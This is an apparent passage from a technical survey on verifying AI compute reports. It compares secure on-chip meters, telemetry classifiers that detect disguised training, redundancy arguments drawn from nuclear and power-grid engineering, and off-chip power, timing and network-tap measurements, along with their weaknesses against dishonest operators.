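A verifier can use these comparisons only if the chip counts the right things and the operator can't reset the counters. O'Gara and colleagues call a counter with this protection a secure meter. They want secure meters to be able to count memory traffic, off-chip traffic, arithmetic operations, total instructions and use of the tensor cores (NVIDIA's name for the matrix units). The list covers four of the five quantities in a full ratio check and includes the running total of operations that NVML and DCGM lack. It leaves out energy, the one quantity that an ordinary electricity meter could help to confirm.

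Unlike today's performance counters, a secure meter would reset only in agreed circumstances, such as the renewal of a licence to use the chip. It would also have to keep its total when the power goes off. O'Gara and colleagues suggest holding the running value in fast memory and copying it to flash memory regularly, perhaps every hour. A capacitor would store enough charge to save the latest value if the power failed between copies. The chip would sign its readings with a private key so that the verifier could tell which chip they came from.

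O'Gara and colleagues say that researchers still need to work out how to adapt performance counters, prevent resets and protect the values from alteration as they move around the chip. They also leave open which measurements best suit compute accounting. They propose the meters for licensing and workload reporting, and they have no data on how well the quantities could be used to check each other.

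*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that even the H100 has no sealed logging. If all the counters are read through one unprotected path, an operator who controls that path can alter every reading. This is the main argument for concentrating on one well-protected meter instead of comparing several.

### Telling training from other work

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests several readings together on a related problem, detecting whether a chip is training a model at all. It uses nine NVML readings collected once a second: processor utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction. Collecting them doesn't measurably slow the chip. According to Rahman and Tajdari, Wave needs a profiling tool that adds 1,200–5,300% to a program's running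 time.

Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 trained a model, 352 ran a finished model and 185 were other cases, such as scientific simulation, video rendering or idling. The researchers tried to disguise 421 of the training runs.

They calculated 166 features for each 30-second window, such as average power and how regularly it rose and fell. They gave these to a random forest, a program that learns from labelled examples and takes a vote among many decision trees. It correctly classified chips as training or not training 98.2% of the time. It wrongly classified 3.06% of the windows without training as training, which would be about 88 false alarms a day on a chip that never trains. When they trained it on eight of the GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it was right at least 99.4% of the time. This is higher than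 the main result, probably because the other eight models had run many of the same workloads.

Rahman and Tajdari also showed why one relation isn't enough. They measured 286 non-training configurations on a version of the H100, and 101 of them (35%) had an arithmetic intensity within the range for training. A verifier who compared only operations with memory bytes couldn't have told these apart from training. The classifier did better because it also used changes over time.

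They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier, producing 20 families of disguise. After training on examples of a family, the classifier detected that family every time. In the more useful test, they left one family out of the training data and measured how often the classifier still caught it.

| Round | Classifier trained only on undisguised work | Retrained classifier, disguise not seen before |
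|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5, attacker knows how the classifier works | Not tested | 43–87% |

The average on unseen disguises was 95.2% without the fifth round and 92.2% with it. In the fifth round the attacker could examine the classifier from the round before, and that classifier's detection rate fell to 6% on some disguises. Rahman and Tajdari consider this a disaster scenario, in which a developer has stolen the regulator's classifier. But it would be normal for the attacker to have the classifier if two states had agreed on it and each had a copy. A published physical relation has an advantage over a learned classifier in that situation, although nobody has measured its size.

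Training on several chips was the hardest to hide. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this partly to the distinctive NVLink traffic that chips produce when they exchange results. None of their nine readings measures NVLink, so the classifier presumably detected the traffic through its effects on other readings, such as power. A verifier with NVLink counters might do better.

Rahman and Tajdari also added features based on physical limits, including total energy use and the correlation between power and memory. They expect energy to become more important as attackers learn to defeat the other features. Training adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass that produces an answer, so processing the same number of tokens takes about three times as much energy in training as in ordinary use. This difference helps directly only if the verifier knows how many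 tokens the chip processed, and that number would usually come from the operator.

To check the power reading, they put a consumer smart plug on a desktop computer with an RTX 5080 and ran 49 workloads, which gave 13,571 pairs of readings. Over the 13 undisguised workloads, including an idle one, the best fit was

wall power ≈ 0.97 × NVML power + 76 W

The slope was close to one, so an extra watt on the chip's own reading matched about an extra watt at the wall. The fit was loose, with a typical error of 38 W. Some disguises also kept the computer's main processor busy, which raised the gap between the two readings from 68–80 W to 180–230 W because NVML covers only the GPU. The wall measurement therefore gave independent support for the chip's power reading and detected activity that the other counters missed, but the test used only one desktop machine.

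Rahman and Tajdari say their results depend on three hardware guarantees. The monitor must read the counters through a path that the operator can't tamper with. The chip must sign the readings and show that they are fresh, so that nobody can substitute a recording of permitted work. The monitoring software must prove that it is the approved version. In their tests, the attackers changed the workload but never the readings. Rahman and Tajdari wrote all the disguises in a standard machine-learning framework, tested only NVIDIA chips, and used at most eight GPUs at once.

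The experiment therefore supports the claim that several easily collected readings contain more information than one. It provides little evidence about detecting falsified operation counts, because the classifier identifies the kind of work and not the amount. Even if it correctly labeled every window of a training run as training, the operator could still report only half the operations.

### Comparing a run with a trusted recording

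*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compares several counters with readings from an earlier trusted run to detect an intruder interfering with someone else's program on a GPU. It records the counters during a normal run and divides the recording into segments, one for each kernel (a program the GPU runs as a unit). A small marker program at the start and end of each kernel shows up in a counter that ordinary programs rarely use, which lets the software line up the new recording with the trusted one.

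To detect attacks that change what the program does, the software monitors the instructions executed, the reads from and writes to the GPU's main memory, and the marker counter. It accepts a stretch of readings if their correlation with the trusted recording is above 0.8, and raises an alarm after four mismatches in a row. Almusaddar and colleagues tested it on two NVIDIA GPUs, with 100 normal recordings and 100 recordings under attack for each program.

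| Attack | Average detection | Average false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Redirecting the program to other code | 96% | 9% |
| Skipping parts of a neural network | 95% | 2% |
| Corrupting memory by repeated access | 100% | 4% |
| Slowing the program by blocking memory | 100% | 4% |

The false alarms came mainly from short kernels. When the software collected fewer than about 20 readings per kernel, one program's false-alarm rate reached 25%. Other programs running on the same GPU also made normal recordings look less alike. Almusaddar and colleagues therefore designed a version with the comparison built into the chip, which would slow programs by 4.6% on average. They tested it only in a simulator modelled on an old and much smaller GPU.

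The most useful idea for compute reports is the trusted recording, which could replace the wide range of honest ratios for all workloads with a narrow range for the declared workload. The verifier might supervise an hour of the declared training job, measure its cycles, bytes and joules per operation, and use those ratios to check the remaining weeks. Dividing the run into segments would also help, because training steps, evaluation and saving the model each have different ratios.

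The detection rates don't apply to compute reports, because Almusaddar and colleagues assume the attacker can't tamper with the counters, whereas an operator may control everything that reads them. The researchers also knew in advance which programs would run, and the correlation test compares the shapes of recordings, not their totals. A report could therefore understate compute by a third while the shape of each segment looked normal.

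A trusted recording is also a weak point. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) took a similar approach, using 23.4 hours of GPU supply current measured with a sensor around the cable. A monitor trained only on permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. But if the operator trained a model while the verifier was making the reference recording, the monitor could miss later training without raising false alarms on permitted work. A verifier using reference ratios would therefore have to supervise the recording closely or make it on its own chips.

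## The case for one well-protected meter

If all five readings share a read path that the operator controls, the operator can make them agree with a false total. The alternative is to build one operation counter that the operator can't alter, and to put the effort into protecting it instead of comparing five readings.

### One read path for many readings

The sample single-job report from DCGM in NVIDIA's *Feature Overview* lists energy, power, clock speeds, utilisation and memory use. One program collects all five on a computer that the operator administers, so they are not five independent pieces of evidence. NVIDIA's monitoring service for large fleets has a similar design. According to NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale*, one program on each host computer gathers clock speeds, memory use, throttling and memory errors, mostly through DCGM.

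The read paths may also share a component inside the chip. Some NVIDIA chips contain a GPU System Processor that takes over management tasks from the driver. According to NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*, chips that support this processor's firmware use it by default. An attacker who got altered firmware past the manufacturer's signature check might be able to change several readings at once.

### Independent and shared failures

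Suppose an operator has a 10% chance of falsifying any one reading without the verifier noticing. If five readings were independent, the chance of falsifying all five unnoticed would be 0.1^5, or one in 100,000.

Readings with a shared read path aren't independent. Nuclear engineers call the equivalent problem common-cause failure, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines in *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) as the failure of several redundant components from one shared cause. A common way to model it is to assign a fixed share of each component's failures to causes that affect all the components together. Suppose that share is a tenth. Each reading then has a 1% chance of failing from a shared cause, such as the operator's control of the driver, and otherwise a 9% chance of failing alone. The chance that all n readings fail is

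P(n) = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.09^n

| Number of readings | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.001% |

If a shared cause can make all the readings fail together, the fourth and fifth add almost no protection, and no number of readings can bring the chance of failure below 1%. One meter with a 0.5% chance of failing would be safer than all five together.

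These numbers are illustrative, and they probably make the five readings look more reliable than they are. Pumps in a power station fail by accident, but a dishonest operator would look for a weakness that the readings share. If the operator administers the host computer, far more than a tenth of the risk is likely to be shared.

The NRC has had long arguments with power companies about which failures count as independent. After one component fails, companies often try to show that its backups are safe by testing them or by pointing out that they contain different parts. The NRC doesn't accept a successful test of the backups as evidence against a shared cause, and says that companies often overlook organisational causes, such as a poor maintenance process. Similarly, five sensors can use five different circuits and still depend on one operator, so agreement between their readings doesn't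 show that nobody changed them together.

### How many meters need protection

Electricity grids have many meters and a similar problem. Control rooms work out the state of a grid from the equation

z = Hθ + e

Here z is the list of meter readings, θ is the unknown state of the grid, H describes the physics connecting the two, and e is measurement error. Software estimates θ, calculates what the meters should have shown, and raises an alarm if the gap between those values and the actual readings is large. If an attacker adds false data of the form Hc, where c is any change in the state, the readings become H(θ + c) + e, which is what an untampered grid in the state θ + c would produce. According to *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013), the gap is then the same as it would be without the attack, and grid operators can prevent such attacks by securing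 a well-chosen set of meters.

*Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) shows that the defender of a grid with N connection points has to protect N − 1 meters, however many meters there are. For a standard test grid with 14 points, that means 13 meters. N − 1 is also the number of unknowns, because one point serves as the reference for the others.

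The same reasoning applies to a compute report. If the verifier knows how many cycles, bytes and joules a job uses per operation, the number of operations is the only unknown, and one protected reading of any of these quantities is enough to find it. Each ratio the verifier doesn't know adds another unknown. A protected energy reading then leaves some room for a false operation count, up to 42% of the operations in the example of an H100 running for a day. A protected count of the operations themselves needs no ratio to interpret it, so the only error left is the counter's own.

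### The burden of extra readings

The range of values an honest report can show differs between chips and kinds of work. Checking four independent ratios on five chip models and three kinds of work would therefore require 60 ranges, and rival states would have to agree on all of them. More ratios also produce more false alarms. If each of four ratio tests independently flags 1% of honest reports, about 3.9% of honest reports will be flagged at least once.

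When two readings conflict, the verifier also has to find out which one is wrong. Even the sample report in NVIDIA's documentation has a small conflict. It lists 15,758 joules for a job lasting 110.33 seconds, an average of 143 W, but gives the average power as 150 W. This is probably because DCGM samples power at intervals, so its average is only approximate. But in a dispute between governments, a 5% gap like this could take a long time to settle.

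### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe in detail how a protected meter could work. Their flexHEG system has two main parts. The guarantee processor is a small computer that monitors an AI chip and checks claims about its work, and the secure enclosure protects the processor from physical tampering. To verify past work, they think the enclosure only needs to be tamper-evident, meaning it shows signs of having been opened. An operator might get away with opening a few enclosures, but probably not a large number. For guarantees about future work, the enclosure also has to disable the chip if someone breaks in.

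In the stronger version of the design, the guarantee processor has direct access to the route that data and instructions take into and out of the chip. Petrie and Aarne call the component on this route an interlock. An interlock can treat the chip as a black box, so the verifier can rely less on the chip's internal workings. One way to add an interlock to existing machines is to replace the network card that connects each chip to the wider cluster.

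The interlock needs a running count of the operations on its own chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest it could read the performance counters, scan the code the chip runs, or estimate the count from power use. They assume one of these works well enough and focus on adding up the counts from many chips.

Simple addition would count some work twice. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back with a count of 3,000. If the first chip adds this to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, when the true total is 3,000. The design avoids this by keeping a separate entry for every chip:

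1. Each chip restarts with its memory cleared. Its interlock creates a new identity number and sets the count to zero.
2. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock attaches its whole log. The log lists every chip whose work could have contributed to the data, with a count for each.
3. The receiving interlock adds any new chips to its own log. If a chip is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

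In the example, the first chip's log ends with 2,000 operations for itself and 1,000 for the second chip. For a million chips, the log would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips normally exchange.

This count stays with the data, so a finished model can carry a signed record of the computing that went into it. That would help detect an operator who reports accurate readings but lies about what the work was. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who claims to use 80% of a data centre for serving users and 20% for training, when all of it is training one large model. The record would show that every chip had contributed to that model.

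An operator could still bring in the results of earlier computing as if they were ordinary data. The interlock would record a hash, a short fingerprint, of anything that came from outside, so that an auditor could later check its origin. Alternatively, the system could delay such data. Petrie and Aarne calculate that, with a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run and a three-month delay, it would take at least 30 months to reach 10^27 FLOP in stages. They also note that the tally might miss a chip's work if the chip never sends out the result.

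The guarantee processor could be much simpler than an AI chip, and its designers could publish the design without revealing the chipmaker's secrets. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a companion report, recommends developing an open-source version, perhaps by extending existing security processors. Rival states would find one small published design easier to inspect than five sets of counters spread across a proprietary chip.

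### Three designs for an on-chip meter

Ansari classifies on-chip metering as "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing flexHEG prototype, but it measures power.

| Design | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip | The blocks back each other up | Every block is exposed, with no single barrier around them |
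| One guarantee processor in an enclosure | All the protection can go into one barrier | A single point of failure, with an unknown effect on speed |
| Existing performance counters | Cheapest | Weakest against a hostile operator |

The comparison partly supports concentrating protection in one place. The proposal for distributed blocks allots about 40,000 transistors to each block, and Ansari doubts that this leaves enough room for defences against attackers who extract secrets by measuring power use or disrupting the circuit. An enclosure needs those defences only once. Ansari recommends existing counters for near-term domestic regulation, where companies cooperate, and enclosed processors for international agreements.

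The protection doesn't have to be perfect. Ansari argues that a meter should make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and non-state groups, and should leave evidence if a state attacks it. This follows the approach of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which relies on seals and inspections to reveal tampering. A state could open and alter a single chip in a specialised laboratory, but doing this to thousands of chips one at a time is implausible.

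### Estimating operations from power

If one reading is enough, power is an obvious candidate because every chip already measures it. A research fellow at the University of Chicago has tested how well a verifier who can't see the code can estimate training operations from power and a few other readings.

The first experiment used a Jetson Orin Nano, a small single-board computer with an NVIDIA GPU. The researcher trained language models on random text in 26 configurations and kept the 21 that used the GPU at least 80% of the time. The researcher then fitted the estimator to 14 of these and tested it on the other seven, repeating this for 200 random splits. The average error was 4.5%, with almost no tendency to overestimate or underestimate. However, in 59% of the splits, the estimate for at least one workload was off by more than 10%.

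The second experiment used two V100s, an older data-centre GPU, connected by NVLink. It covered 88 configurations, each run ten times. The researcher collected power, memory activity and NVLink traffic, and estimated the operations by subtracting the energy that went into other things:

C ≈ (E_net − a × Q − b × Q_link − P₀ × L) / r

E_net is the energy above the idle level, Q and Q_link are the bytes moved through memory and over NVLink, and a and b are the corresponding energies per byte. As before, P₀ is overhead power, L is time in seconds and r is energy per operation. The researcher fitted the constants to two thirds of the configurations and tested them on the rest.

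| Estimator | Readings | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | Power, memory and NVLink | 15.1% |
| Linear formula | Power and memory | 15.1% |
| Linear formula | Power only | 12.9% |
| Neural network, two versions | All three, with ratios between them | 10.4% |

The linear formula was more accurate with power alone than with all three readings, probably because energy, memory traffic and operations rise together on a busy chip, so the extra constants mostly fitted noise in the calibration runs. The researcher concluded that a verifier might need only power meters, without devices to monitor the links. The neural network was even more accurate, but no version of it used power alone, so the improvement could have come from the extra readings or from the more flexible model.

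The researcher then tried to mislead the estimators with five strategies. He or she could change the workload or the chips' settings but not the readings, and the altered jobs could use at most twice the normal GPU time. Most of the strategies had little effect. The strongest raised the median error to about 25%, and in the worst configuration the estimate was 41% too low. An error that large would make a run of 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP appear to be at the European threshold of 10^25. The neural network, the most accurate estimator on ordinary workloads, was also the easiest to mislead. Another strategy caused the monitoring software to record one job as four, which would matter if a limit applied to each job separately.

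The same person designed both the estimators and the attacks, and it is unclear whether the altered workloads would have trained a useful model. Even so, the result is a warning against relying on power alone. Protecting the meter stops an operator from changing the reading, but the verifier still has to convert joules into operations, which was the weak point in this test.

### Why a reading can be useless for estimation but useful as a check

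The V100 results seem to show that memory and NVLink readings aren't worth collecting. That doesn't follow, because a consistency check uses them differently.

Suppose memory traffic were exactly proportional to energy in every honest run. Anyone who knew the energy could calculate the traffic, so measuring the traffic would not improve an estimate of the operations. It would still be an excellent check on the energy reading, since changing either number alone would break the proportion. In general, the more accurately one reading predicts another, the better the second works as a check and the less it can improve the estimate.

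In practice, the honest ratio of bytes to joules varies. If it stays within 10% of its typical value, an operator who lowers the energy reading by more than about 18% and leaves the byte count unchanged will always push the reported ratio outside that range. Whether a smaller change is caught depends on the true ratio.

A reading can also fail to improve an estimate because it is mostly noise, which would make it useless as a check too. The V100 error rates don't show which explanation is correct. To tell them apart, the researcher would have to report how closely memory traffic and energy followed each other across the 88 configurations. The attacks don't help either, because they didn't falsify any readings for a consistency check to detect.

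### The reply in favour of several counters

If someone defeats a single meter, the verifier has no other reading that could reveal the problem. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers can probably get past the best enclosures available today, though they can't say how much it would cost per device. Ansari is more worried that a state could insert a backdoor into every chip during design or manufacturing. Relying on one standard meter would make such a backdoor more valuable.

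In the flexHEG proposal, Petrie and Aarne also recommend using several independent sources of data where possible, because an attacker would have to falsify all of them. They suggest power as a cross-check on other readings, since it is hard to falsify without physical changes. They also consider having three guarantee processors from different manufacturers vote on the result, and having the processor repeat a random sample of the chip's calculations. Their protected meter is therefore one secure place for comparing several readings.

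Once a secure read path exists, sending four more counters along it requires much less extra protection than building the path did. The extra readings can also help if someone has altered a sensor on the board. The path will deliver that sensor's false value unchanged, but readings from other sensors may contradict it.

A protected meter will also take years to arrive. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop one, and another four years before enough chips have it. Petrie and Aarne give a similar range of 3.7 to 7.9 years for hardware built into new chips, although parts added to existing machines could be ready sooner. Until then, a verifier who wants readings from the chips has only the existing counters, and defeating a cross-check of them takes an operator at least some effort.

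Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also argue for redundancy, but between methods that fail for different reasons. They propose six "largely independent" approaches: security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors for quantities such as power, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each could eventually verify compliance on its own, but expect that operators could get around the technical ones until researchers solve many problems.

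An independent reading protects better than another counter on the same read path, as the probability example shows. If five readings share one read path, adding a sixth on that path would leave the chance of total failure at 1%. Adding a reading that shares no cause of failure with the others would cut it to 0.1%, even if that reading had a 10% chance of failing.

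## The case for adding a meter outside the chip

Comparing counters and protecting a single meter both rely on readings from the chip. A third option is an off-chip meter, which the verifier owns and the operator's software can't write to. The main argument for one is that comparing counters can't detect a report in which every quantity is shrunk by the same factor, because the ratios between the quantities stay the same.

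### A change that leaves every ratio alone

Taking logarithms turns each ratio into a difference. Let E_w be the energy a chip uses above its overhead. If each operation uses r joules, E_w / C = r, and

log E_w − log C = log r

The relations with active cycles, memory bytes and link bytes have the same form. Each equation subtracts the logarithm of one reading from the logarithm of another, so adding the same number to every logarithm leaves all the equations unchanged. Adding that number is equivalent to multiplying every reading by the same factor.

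With m readings that depend on the work, there are at most m − 1 independent ratios, so the checks can't detect a report that multiplies all m readings by the same factor. This holds for any number of counters, however narrow the honest range is.

Time doesn't scale in this way. The day lasts 24 hours whatever the chip did, so a report with less work in it has to show more idle time. Idle time isn't suspicious in itself, since chips wait for repairs and for the next job. In the example of an H100 running for a day, with 100 W of overhead, halving everything that depends on the work gives these figures:

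| Quantity for the day | Accurate report | All work halved |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 3.4 × 10^19 | 1.7 × 10^19 |
| Active cycles | 6.3 × 10^13 | 3.2 × 10^13 |
| Memory bytes | 87 PB | 43 PB |
| Link bytes | 8.6 PB | 4.3 PB |
| Energy above overhead | 43.2 MJ | 21.6 MJ |
| Overhead energy | 8.6 MJ | 8.6 MJ |
| Average power | 600 W | 350 W |

The halved report passes all seven earlier checks. It still shows 540,672 operations per active cycle and 1.26 pJ per operation, and its totals are further below every ceiling. Its average power is plausible too, because a chip that worked at 600 W for half the day and idled at 100 W for the other half would average 350 W.

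A meter on the chip's power feed would show 600 W. The 250 W missing from the report adds up to 21.6 MJ over the day, and the operator can't explain it by adjusting ratios, because the meter measures an absolute quantity. The meter adds an equation with only one reading to the logarithmic equations, so a constant added to every logarithm no longer cancels out.

The gap is proportional to the amount of work left out. Leaving out 10% would produce a gap of 50 W, about 8% of the chip's draw. Even the consumer smart plug that Rahman and Tajdari tested, which had a typical error of 38 W, could have shown a gap of 250 W. However, the meter only measures energy, so an operator could still understate the operations by as much as the honest range of energy per operation allows, up to 42% in the earlier example.

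### Which readings need protection

Power grids have the same weakness, since adding false data of the form Hc to the meter readings doesn't change the residual, the gap between the actual readings and the calculated ones. (H is again the matrix that links the grid's state to its readings, and c is any change in the state.) Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, disproved engineers' assumption that false readings always produce large residuals. A compute report with known ratios is a small case of the same problem. After taking logarithms, the only unknown is the amount of work, H is a column of ones, and adding Hc scales every counter by the same factor. Control rooms set the alarm threshold using the number of readings minus the number of unknowns. For five readings and one unknown, that number is four, which matches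 the four independent ratios.

Liu and colleagues point out that their attack is demanding because the attacker has to know the grid's layout and alter the meters. In their simulation of a 300-point test grid, giving one unknown a particular false value usually required compromising 10 of the 1,122 meters. An operator falsifying compute reports would have to change every reading, since each depends on the amount of work. But it would need no inside knowledge, because it owns the chips and its genuine readings already contain the ratios.

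Later papers ruled out two easy fixes, more sophisticated statistics and a more realistic physical model. *Evaluating Power System Vulnerability to False Data Injection Attacks via Scalable Optimization* (2016) notes that no detector based on residuals can find attacks of this kind. *Vulnerabilities of Smart Grid State Estimation against False Data Injection Attack* (2014) describes work that extended the attack from the simplified linear model of a grid to the full nonlinear one. For compute reports, this means a detailed model of a chip's power draw would still accept any report that a smaller honest run could have produced.

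Keeping the physical details secret is also a weak defence. *Targeted False Data Injection Attack against DC State Estimation without Line Parameters* (2021) shows that an attacker needs to know only the layout of the part of the power grid under attack.

Protecting some of the readings does work. Let H_P be the rows of H that belong to the protected readings. The attacker can't change those readings, so an undetectable change exists only if some non-zero c satisfies

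H_P c = 0

The defender has to protect enough readings that c = 0 is the only solution. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that protecting such a set is necessary and sufficient for detection. It also covers checking some of the unknowns directly and independently, which for a compute report might mean re-running part of the declared work.

When the ratios are known, protecting any one of the five readings is enough, but some readings are easier for an outsider to measure than others. Operations and active cycles occur inside the processor, and memory bytes travel between the processor and memory stacks in the same package. Energy and link traffic cross the chip's boundary, where a verifier could attach an instrument. Energy is usually the better choice because a chip working alone may have no link traffic.

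A verifier checking a compute threshold needs only the total across a cluster's chips, so it may not need a protected meter on each one. One meter on a feed shared by several chips measures their combined energy use. Moving work between chips with the same energy per operation changes neither that sum nor the total number of operations. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* addresses a related but harder problem, protecting chosen unknowns with as few meters as possible. It treats this as a known graph theory problem, connecting selected points of a network with the smallest total edge weight, and finds approximate solutions that are nearly as good as the exact ones.

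### Identifying work from the supply current

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested an instrument of this type in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They clamped a current probe around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200, a successor to the H100, and made 930 five-second recordings at 10 million samples per second. The recordings covered 17 open-weight language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and 25 other workloads such as sorting, copying data and idling.

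A random forest then sorted the recordings into training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work. It was right 97% of the time on models it hadn't seen before, compared with 55% for always guessing the most common class. Training stood out because of the optimizer update, the step in which the chip adjusts the model's weights. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory bandwidth to limit this step, so the matrix units do less and the current briefly drops. Almost all the useful signal was at frequencies below 20 kHz. Accuracy was still about 95% when they kept only one sample in 256, so a much slower recorder might be enough.

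Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of making training look like inference, which added 680 recordings and slowed training by 28–69%. They trained a detector on three of the strategies and tested it on the fourth, repeating this for each strategy. It caught at least 99% of the training recordings for three of them, but only 48–88% for the hardest one, depending on the model. Adding a rule that looked for the brief drop in current raised this to at least 98%. They set the rule's threshold so that it added no false alarms on their ordinary recordings, but it did add some when they set the threshold on one part of those recordings and tested it on the rest.

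This probe can't supply the missing absolute reading, because it responds only to changes in current. The detector also ignores the size of the signal, so it would not reveal whether a chip averaged 350 W or 600 W. But the probe could help catch an operator who halves all the readings. That operator has to claim that the chip was idle for half the day, and a recording of a training run made during that time would contradict the claim. Knowing the type of work would also narrow the honest range of energy per operation, which would make a separate energy meter more useful.

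The evidence comes from a single chip. Each workload ran in a continuous loop, and the inference recordings covered only prompt processing, not the token-by-token generation that takes up much of the time when a model serves users. Gargiulo and Kulp describe their attacks as first insights and expect that someone could design subtler ones.

Other sensors could also measure the steady current. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors pay for research projects, Rahman plans to add magnetic, temperature and sound sensors to a machine with six consumer GPUs, because an operator could falsify the readings from NVIDIA's software. The magnetic sensors are Hall-effect sensors, which respond to constant currents. The proposal contains no results.

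### Timing a chip's answers

A verifier can also use its own clock as the absolute reading. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared and colleagues send a chip small tasks and time the answers, on the assumption that neither the chip nor its host computer is trustworthy. A chip that is busy with something else answers late. They tested four kinds of task:

| Task | What it mainly occupies | Chip tested |
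|---|---|---|
| Searching for an input with a rare hash value | Memory and general arithmetic units | T4 |
| A long chain of calculations, each of which needs the last result | General arithmetic units | T4 |
| Puzzles based on large matrix multiplications | Matrix units | H100 |
| Hashing data that should be in the chip's own memory | Memory capacity and bandwidth | H100 |

Answers took longer when a language model was running on the same chip, and larger models generally caused longer delays. The matrix puzzle comes closest to what a verifier of compute reports needs, because it competes for the matrix units that do almost all the operations in training.

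The memory test showed the largest difference. The researchers stored 60 GB of random data on an H100 and then asked, at unpredictable moments, for a hash that required reading it. The answer took over 350 milliseconds longer if the data had moved to the host computer's memory. When they ran a 72-billion-parameter model on the same chip, part of the data no longer fit, and the delay revealed this.

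These tests suit the uniform-scaling problem because they can check a claim that a chip is idle. An idle chip can fill 60 GB of its 80 GB of memory with random data and lose nothing, which a busy chip can't easily do. The verifier could run the tests only on chips that the operator has declared idle, which would avoid most of the overhead. Monfared and colleagues found that the other three tests noticeably increased power use, and that at least two of them slowed the model running alongside.

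Random timing makes occasional tests more effective than they might seem. If tests arrive at random moments and a share p of the supposedly idle time was really busy, the chance that at least one of n tests arrives during busy time is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* applies this formula to random audits of AI workloads. With 300 checks, a verifier has a 95% chance of catching a violation that affects 1% of the items. The researchers' tests averaged about one a minute, so 300 would take about five hours.

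That calculation assumes each test gives the right answer, and nobody knows how often it would. Monfared and colleagues set no formal threshold for a late answer and didn't measure how often the tests raise false alarms or miss activity. They ran the tests alongside finished models, not training runs. They say the tests signal activity but don't prove what a chip executed. The tests could show that a chip reported as idle was busy, but they don't count operations, so the verifier would still have to find out how much work the chip did.

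### Taps on the network

Link traffic is the other quantity that crosses a chip's boundary. A network tap copies the data passing along a cable. If it only had to count bytes, its output would be one number. In the example, that number would be 8.6 PB for the day, while the false report gives 4.3 PB.

Baker and colleagues consider it very difficult to tap the connections between chips, because these carry terabytes per second and NVLink is proprietary. The connections between servers carry around 100 GB/s and follow more open standards, so they would be easier to modify. But a tap there would miss all the traffic between chips inside one server. The ratio of bytes to operations would then depend heavily on how the operator had split the job, so the reading would be a poor guide to the amount of work.

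Baker and colleagues' main proposal for taps is more ambitious than counting. The taps would record random samples of the data and programs sent to the chips, since a full recording would fill a one-terabyte disk every 0.1 to 10 seconds. The verifier would re-run some of the samples on trusted chips and check that the cluster ran only the declared work. They call that check an unsolved problem. The proposal also requires the operator to leave the traffic unencrypted or share its keys.

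Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting the taps at the edge of the data centre, on every link to the outside world. The verifier would receive only hashes of the traffic. The operator would keep the traffic and have to produce any part the verifier later asked for. A part that didn't match its hash would expose a false record. Glass splitters in the fibre would let the operator see exactly what the verifier's devices send out, so neither side would have to trust the other's electronics. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

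A network tap at the edge of the building can't measure how much computation happens inside, because a training run can last for months and send out little except a finished model. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their design, which is meant to stop an operator from secretly getting results out, doesn't directly prevent undeclared work.

In his overview, Cankaya argues that even a correct total would not be enough. He expects that checking only a model's training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, would fail to catch secret development, because such totals reveal little about what a model is or how people use it. He wants evidence that identifies every individual piece of work. This objection is strong for an arms-control treaty that bans particular models or uses, but it matters less for laws such as the AI Act, where the threshold is a number of operations.

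### Accounting for every chip-hour

Baker and colleagues use off-chip sensors for what they call compute accounting, in which the verifier measures how much computing a data centre did and checks that the declared work explains nearly all of it. Each of their six layers of verification has to cover two questions: whether the declared work was as described and whether there was any undeclared work. Power sensors address only undeclared work, and only in data centres the verifier already knows about. Re-running random segments of the declared work would check that it was as described, and tracking chips from the factory onwards would help find hidden data centres.

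They describe three ways to do the accounting, and the simplest needs only a rough meter. Electricity meters show how many hours each chip was active, and the declared operations explain some of those hours:

hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

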